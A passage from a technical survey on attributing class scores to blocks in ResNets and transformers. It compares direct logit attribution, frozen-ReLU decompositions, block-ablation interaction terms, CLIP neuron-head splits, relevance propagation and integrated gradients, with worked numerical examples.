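Here e(u, v) is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. In ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the target class, but a circuit that favored this class on every image would also score well on that test. Circuits for the same class from different samples of images had a connection overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that several partly different circuits can do the same job.

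The formula works unchanged within a stage of a pre-activation ResNet, where the input to each block is also a plain sum. In a post-activation ResNet, clipping can make the formula fail even without patching. If a channel starts at 2 and two blocks add −3 and then 1, the plain sum is 0, but the channel ends at 1 because the intermediate value of −1 is clipped to 0. This clipping also makes it harder to split a ResNet-50's class score into contributions from its blocks.

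One could still patch a single connection by recalculating all the additions and ReLUs between the two blocks, but its effect would then depend on which other connections were already patched. For example, replacing the −3 with −10 changes nothing here, but it would if the channel had held 5. Patching whole filters, as Hadad and colleagues do, doesn't require this recalculation because every later block receives the same altered stream.

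## 2025–2026: splitting a class score into contributions from blocks

In transformers, researchers use direct logit attribution to calculate how much each block contributes to an output score. The same breakdown would be useful for a ResNet's class scores, such as "dog", but in a standard ResNet the ReLU after each addition complicates the calculation. Several studies have tried to work around this.

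### Direct logit attribution in a transformer

Leaving out normalization, the final state of a transformer's stream is

h_L = e + Σᵢ aᵢ + Σᵢ mᵢ,

where e is the embedding, aᵢ the output of attention layer i and mᵢ the output of MLP layer i. The logit of a token y is the dot product of h_L with a learned vector r_y. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

logit(y) = r_y·e + Σᵢ r_y·aᵢ + Σᵢ r_y·mᵢ.

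Each term is the direct contribution of one component. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the attention terms further, by head and by the token each head takes information from. This shows how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next word.

Normalization complicates this because it divides the stream by a standard deviation that depends on all the components. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) fixes the standard deviation at its value for the given input, so that the contributions approximately add up to the logit. But this assigns a contribution to a component that only lengthens the stream, even though normalization cancels its effect. *READ* (2026), a study of video models, avoids this by replacing r_y with the gradient of the logit, averaged over the path from the state before a block to the state after it. A gradient at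 a single point would be inaccurate because the median block moved the stream by 23.8% of its length and the first block by 97%. An ordinary ResNet has no such normalization before its classifier.

A direct contribution shows which component last wrote the information, which may not be where the information came from. If layer 3 recognizes an animal and layer 30 turns this into the animal's name, the contribution appears at layer 30. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measured how the difference between two answers' logits changed in one language model when the classes in the task were swapped. The total change was −1.33. Layers 30 to 35 contributed −1.12, while the late MLP layers contributed +0.25. Tracing the information back to its source required separate experiments.

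The method also works in vision transformers. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly each attention head favors a convex completion of a shape over a concave one.

### A channel that the ReLU clips

For a ResNet, the same approach would add up what all the blocks wrote to each channel, average over positions and multiply by the classifier's weights. This gives the right answer only if no ReLU on the stream changes a negative value to zero.

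In the earlier example, a channel starts at 2, block A writes −3 to it, and block B then writes +1. The channel ends at 1 because of clipping, although the plain sum is 0. If the classifier gives this channel a positive weight for "dog", the channel raises the dog score, while the plain sum implies that it has no effect.

The split can be repaired for one image at a time. On a given image, each ReLU either passes a value on or sets it to zero. Let m be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so that ReLU(z) = m·z. For the example channel,

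h₁ = m_A·(2 − 3)

h₂ = m_B·(h₁ + 1) = m_A·m_B·2 + m_A·m_B·(−3) + m_B·1.

Here m_A is 0 and m_B is 1, so the starting value and block A contribute 0 and block B contributes 1, which adds up to the correct result. In general, a write counts only if the ReLU after its own block and all later ReLUs let it through. Within a stage, the final value of a channel at one position is the sum of everything blocks wrote there since a ReLU last set it to zero. At a downsampling block, the contributions pass through the shortcut's convolution and batch normalization. Both are linear apart from a constant, which becomes an extra term.

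The repaired split is exact, but it no longer predicts what happens if a block is missing. In a transformer, setting normalization aside, a component's direct contribution is how much the logit would fall if its write were removed and all other writes stayed the same. In the example, block A's contribution is 0. Yet if A's −3 were removed and block B still wrote +1, the channel would go from 2 to 3 instead of ending at 1. In a real network, block B would also receive a different input and probably write something else.

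In the last stage of a pre-activation ResNet, only one batch normalization and one ReLU come between the plain sum and the spatial average. Freezing this single ReLU gives the contribution of block i to class c:

Σₖ w(c, k) · a(k) · meanₚ[m(k, p) · Fᵢ(k, p)],

where a(k) is the batch normalization's multiplier for channel k, m(k, p) is 1 if the ReLU is on at position p, and Fᵢ(k, p) is what the block wrote there. Removing a block could still switch this ReLU on or off. Writes from earlier stages have also passed through a ReLU on the way into each downsampling block.

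### Freezing the whole network

Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, froze all the nonlinear steps, including the ReLUs inside blocks and the choices made by max pooling. For a given image, a frozen classifier computes

y = F·x + r,

where x holds the pixels, F has one weight per pixel value for each class, and r is the score that remains if all pixel values are zero. To find r, the researchers ran a second, all-zero input through the network and made every ReLU repeat the on/off decision it had made for the real image.

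The path count of Veit and colleagues also holds for a single image once all the ReLUs are frozen. Each block's function is then linear apart from a constant, so three blocks split into eight paths, plus some terms for the constants.

In ResNet-152, r supplied 81.1% of the score on average over 100 ImageNet validation images, so the weights F supplied less than a fifth. Across networks, the share from r ranged from 78.5% in AlexNet to 95.0% in DenseNet-161.

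The term r still depends on the image. All of it comes from the network's bias terms, which in a ResNet are mainly the offsets of its batch normalizations. These are the same for every image, but the image determines which of them get past the ReLUs. The 81.1% also depends on which color counts as zero. Subtracting a constant from every pixel, as image preprocessing usually does, moves part of the score from F·x to r without changing the network's output.

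For networks without shortcuts, Navarrete Michelini and colleagues could divide r among the layers:

r = Σᵢ Qᵢ·b̂ᵢ,

where b̂ᵢ holds the biases of layer i that its ReLU lets through, and Qᵢ is the product of all later frozen layers. In VGG-19, most of the score came from the first two layers and the three layers before the fully connected ones. In versions trained with batch normalization, the largest contribution came from just before the fully connected layers. The formula does not cover ResNets as it stands, but an equivalent one would only need to include the shortcut in the matrix for each block.

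### Switching blocks on and off

Another way to split a class score starts by testing the network with blocks removed. In *Do ResNets Route?* (2026), Yan, Chen and colleagues ran a pretrained ResNet-18 on 10,000 images with all 256 on/off combinations of its eight blocks. When a block was off, its shortcut stayed in place, including any convolution on it.

Let v(T) be the logit of the predicted class when only the blocks in the set T are on. Each set of blocks S then gets the term

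Δ(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T).

The term for a single block A is v(A) − v(none), the effect of adding A to a network that has only shortcuts. The term for two blocks is v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none), the part of their joint effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. All 256 terms add up exactly to the full network's logit. Adding only the terms whose blocks all remain gives the logit after any deletion, so this split does predict the effect of removing a block.

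In the example channel, v(none) = 2, v(A) = 0, v(B) = 3 and v(A, B) = 1, assuming each block always writes the same amount. The table compares the split based on these values with the other ways of splitting the channel's final value of 1. One of these treats the ReLU as a separate component that adds 1 by raising −1 to 0.

| Method | Start | Block A | Block B | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
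| Adding up the writes | 2 | −3 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Adding up the writes, with the ReLU as a component | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 for the ReLU | 1 |
| Freezing the ReLUs | 0 | 0 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Switching blocks on and off | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 for A and B jointly | 1 |

Three of the methods give the correct total, but their values for block A's contribution are −3, 0 and −2. An exact total therefore doesn't guarantee that each block has only one sensible value.

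In ResNet-18, joint terms, which depend on several blocks together, are large. Yan and colleagues squared all the terms and found that sets of four to six blocks accounted for 71.6% of the total, while sets of up to three accounted for 14.2%. Sets of five blocks had the largest share in ResNet-18, and sets of ten had the largest share in ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks and 65,536 combinations. A list with one number per block would leave out most of that total.

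Part of the pattern, however, follows from the formula. The term for a set of k blocks combines 2ᵏ different logits, half of them with a minus sign, so random variation in the logits makes the terms for larger sets larger. If the 256 logits were unrelated random numbers with the same variance, sets of four to six blocks would hold 71.7% of the total and sets of up to three would hold 8.8%. The average set size, weighted by the squared terms, would be 5.3. The measured average is 5.0, so ResNet-18 is hard to distinguish from noise by this measure. Random logits would also produce the same growth of individual terms with set size that Yan and colleagues cite when they conclude that the peak is not merely due to the number of possible sets.

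The average output of all 256 combinations of ResNet-18's eight blocks gave the same prediction as the full network on 0.6% of images. This is probably because most combinations leave out several blocks, so the remaining blocks receive inputs unlike any they received in training. The result is strong evidence against treating ResNet-18 as an ensemble whose members are weighted equally.

The terms still carry information about the image. When Yan and colleagues matched images by which 32 terms were largest, the closest match had the same class 24.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. They call this soft routing, in which different images rely on different combinations of blocks. But each term contributes to the logit of the predicted class, so two images with the same prediction also share the classifier weights used to compute their terms. Using all 1,000 logits instead of one reduced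 the gap in similarity between same-class and different-class pairs from at most 0.125 to at most 0.036. Most of the apparent routing may come from using a different logit for each class.

Smaller block outputs would make the split simpler. When Yan and colleagues multiplied every block's output by 0.1, sets of up to three blocks accounted for 99.7% of the total. The expansion by Dherin and Munn would suggest this, since a joint term for k blocks shrinks with the k-th power of the multiplier. But the network no longer worked. Even at a multiplier of 0.5, its predictions matched the original ones on only 5.2% of images, so ResNet-18 evidently depends on blocks that make large changes.

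Smaller components have too many combinations to try them all. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) treats each of the 22,720 convolutional filters in a ResNet-50 as a component. It estimates a score for each filter from a sample of ablations, then checks how well the scores predict the effect of ablating other sets of filters.

### The last layer of CLIP-ResNet

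If the ReLUs between blocks are the problem, one option is to split only what comes after the last of them. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, did this for CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions by turning both into vectors in the same space. To classify a photograph, CLIP picks the text, such as "A photo of a dog", whose vector is closest to the image's. Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet for the images, with an attention layer in place of the usual spatial averaging.

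Each head of this attention layer takes a weighted average over the image positions and multiplies it by its own matrix. Bu and Gandelsman write the image's vector as a sum over all pairs of a neuron n and a head h:

image vector = Σₙ Σₕ [Σₚ aₕ(p) · z(n, p)] · Wₕ(n)

A "neuron" here is one channel of the last feature map, and z(n, p) is its value at position p. Head h gives this position the weight aₕ(p), and Wₕ(n) is row n of the head's matrix. The positions include an extra one for the average of all the others. Because each neuron-head pair contributes a vector in the shared space, Bu and Gandelsman can compare that vector directly with words.

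They report that a single direction is enough to describe each pair. Keeping only that direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%, whereas keeping one direction per neuron, with all heads combined, reduced it to 66.9%. The result for pairs follows from the formula, because the expression in square brackets is a single number and Wₕ(n) is a fixed vector, so a pair can only contribute along one direction. The result for neurons is more informative, because a neuron's contribution could spread over as many directions as there are heads, yet one direction preserved most of the accuracy and four brought it to 70.0%.

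Relatively few pairs matter. Bu and Gandelsman ranked them by the size of their contributions and replaced the bottom 80% with their averages, which lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs also worked far better than keeping the top 10% of neurons, but this comparison favors pairs, because keeping a neuron means keeping its pairs with every head, including the unimportant ones.

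Some neuron-head pairs are more specific than their neurons. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies, and its contribution through head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. But one of the top images for this pair is unrelated, and the pair's automatic text description lists "butterfly" and "grizzlies" but no word for clothing. Bu and Gandelsman found that pairs in general remain polysemantic.

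Bu and Gandelsman used the split to label regions of photographs without further training. Their labels overlapped with the correct ones by 26.2% on average, compared with 22.8% for an earlier method on the same network and 40.1% for a method based on a vision transformer.

In an ordinary ResNet, average pooling is followed by a linear layer, so channel k contributes w(c, k) · mean(k) to the logit for class c. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) uses this linearity to divide the difference between an image's logit and a baseline among learned concepts and image positions. Neither approach divides the logit among the blocks that produced the last feature map.

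### Passing relevance back through the shortcut

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes all the way back to the pixels. It starts with the score of one class and distributes it over the last layer, then over the layer before, and so on. Each unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same. A common rule divides the relevance Rⱼ of unit j in proportion to what each unit i contributed to it:

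Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is typically the activation of unit i times its weight to unit j. This rule does not specify how to treat the two paths that meet at a ResNet's additions.

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) split the relevance between the shortcut and the block in proportion to the absolute values they contribute. If the shortcut contributes s and the block f, the shortcut receives |s| / (|s| + |f|) of the relevance and the block receives the rest. For example, if s = 5, f = −3 and their sum of 2 has a relevance of 2, the shortcut receives 1.25 and the block 0.75. The block receives positive relevance even though it lowered the value, whereas freezing the ReLU would give the shortcut 5 and the block −3. Both splits preserve the total.

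Otsuki and colleagues tested their relevance maps by adding pixels to an empty image in order of relevance, then removing them from the full image in the same order. With a good map, the predicted probability of the class rises quickly in the first test and falls quickly in the second. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, their method scored 54.5%, against 37.1% for Grad-CAM, a popular method for making such maps, and 1.1% for ordinary LRP.

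The rule for dividing relevance between shortcut and block explains little of this lead. An equal split scored 51.7%, and sending all the relevance through the block wherever the shortcut had no convolution scored 51.0%. Rounding the finished map to a few levels explains more of it. Without rounding, the second rule scored 37.6%, about the same as Grad-CAM.

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, change LRP to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, which can happen when positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel. In a ResNet-50, these divisions made one standard version of LRP overflow. Nyiri and Gibaru divide by the number of inputs instead. The relevance from the two paths into a block can then differ greatly in scale, and simply adding the two caused visible artifacts. They therefore rescale each path so that its total relevance is the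 same at the start of the block as at the end. They attribute similar artifacts in earlier work mainly to the shortcuts of downsampling blocks, which use only every second position in each direction.

On 2,000 synthetic images, their method found small sets of pixels that preserved ResNet-50's predictions better than the sets found by another version of LRP. Like Otsuki and colleagues, they wanted maps of important pixels. The relevance entering each block could also serve as that block's score, but the example with 5 and −3 shows how much this score would depend on the chosen rule.

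### Contributions of channels in ResNet-50

Integrated gradients handle a ReLU that switches on or off without choosing a rule for it. The method gradually changes a baseline image, such as an all-zero one, into the real image. At each step, it multiplies the change in a hidden unit by the current gradient of the score with respect to that unit, and it adds up the results:

Cⱼ = ∫ (∂y/∂hⱼ) · (dhⱼ/dα) dα,

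where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. Suppose that the score is y = ReLU(h − 1) and h rises from 0 to 3. The gradient is 0 until h reaches 1, and 1 after that, so the contribution is 2, which equals the score. Multiplying the final activation by the final gradient would give 3.

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, applied this to a ResNet-50 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ten steps per image. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions. Within any one layer, the channels' contributions together account for the whole change in the score between the baseline and the real image. Because each layer accounts for the same change, contributions from different layers cannot be added together, and the method doesn't divide the score among blocks. The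 same integral could, however, divide the score between the shortcut and the block at each addition.

At every depth, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. In early layers, the channels that raised the score most at some positions also tended to lower it most at others. This link weakened with depth, so channels in later layers tended to either mainly raise the score or mainly lower it.

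Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions at each layer to find groups of channels, called modes, that tend to contribute together. To test the modes, they picked those most correlated with a class and removed the channels with the largest weights. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize black widows but not other classes. Across all classes, modes found from contributions worked better than modes found from activations.

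These are interventions on the network, so they are stronger evidence than the fact that contributions add up. But the comparison with activations slightly favors contributions, because Melander and colleagues measured each image's contributions to the logit of its predicted class. The contributions therefore already reflect which class the network chose, an advantage that activations lack.

Removing channels became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7, which the researchers suggest may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does in part of their supplement, block 7 is the downsampling block at the start of stage 3. The number of channels doubles there, so removing the same percentage also means removing twice as many channels.

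The study also shows why a single block's score is hard to interpret. Removing an entire attention or MLP layer from a vision transformer lowered performance by only about 10%, because the shortcut carried the earlier state past the missing layer. Contributions measured inside such a layer cannot account for the whole score.

### Is an additive stream linear?

So far, the transformer's plain sum has been the standard that ResNets fail to meet. Zhang and colleagues express the usual view that this sum lets researchers divide a prediction among components. John Hewitt, a computer scientist, argues in the undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the sum offers much less than researchers often assume.

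Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. Each state is an unweighted sum of earlier outputs, but those outputs depend on one another. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at one layer, all later layers receive different inputs and produce different outputs, so the final state does not change by v or by any simple function of v. The additive form therefore does not guarantee that interventions such as adding a vector, or readings such as the logit lens, will work.

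Hewitt adds that a network without shortcuts can be written as the same kind of sum, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on all the others. Since every network can be written this way, having such a sum doesn't make a network linear in a useful sense.

A post-activation ResNet lies between these two cases. With its ReLUs frozen, everything written to a channel at one position before a ReLU last set it to zero has weight 0, and everything written since has weight 1. If no ReLU sets the channel to zero, all blocks get credit, as in a transformer's stream, whereas if the second-to-last block's ReLU was the last to do so, all the credit goes to the last block, as in a plain network.

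The weights do affect direct logit attribution. In a plain network, the whole sum comes from the last layer, which is correct but useless. In a transformer, the sum shows which layers produced the parts of the final state that the classifier uses. Hewitt accepts that the step from this state to the prediction is linear before the conversion to probabilities. His objection applies when someone uses these contributions to predict what would happen if a layer were missing or different.

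Hewitt does not dismiss the tools. Adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behavior in the intended way, at least approximately, and he suggests that shortcuts may make it easier for training to find functions that work like this. He argues that researchers should judge each method by its results, not by the architecture.

The same standard applies to ResNets, where a ReLU after each addition does not by itself make a method fail. For example, one could easily test the frozen split by comparing each block's contribution with the change in the logit when that block is removed. The 256 combinations that Yan and colleagues ran on ResNet-18 already include all eight single-block deletions.
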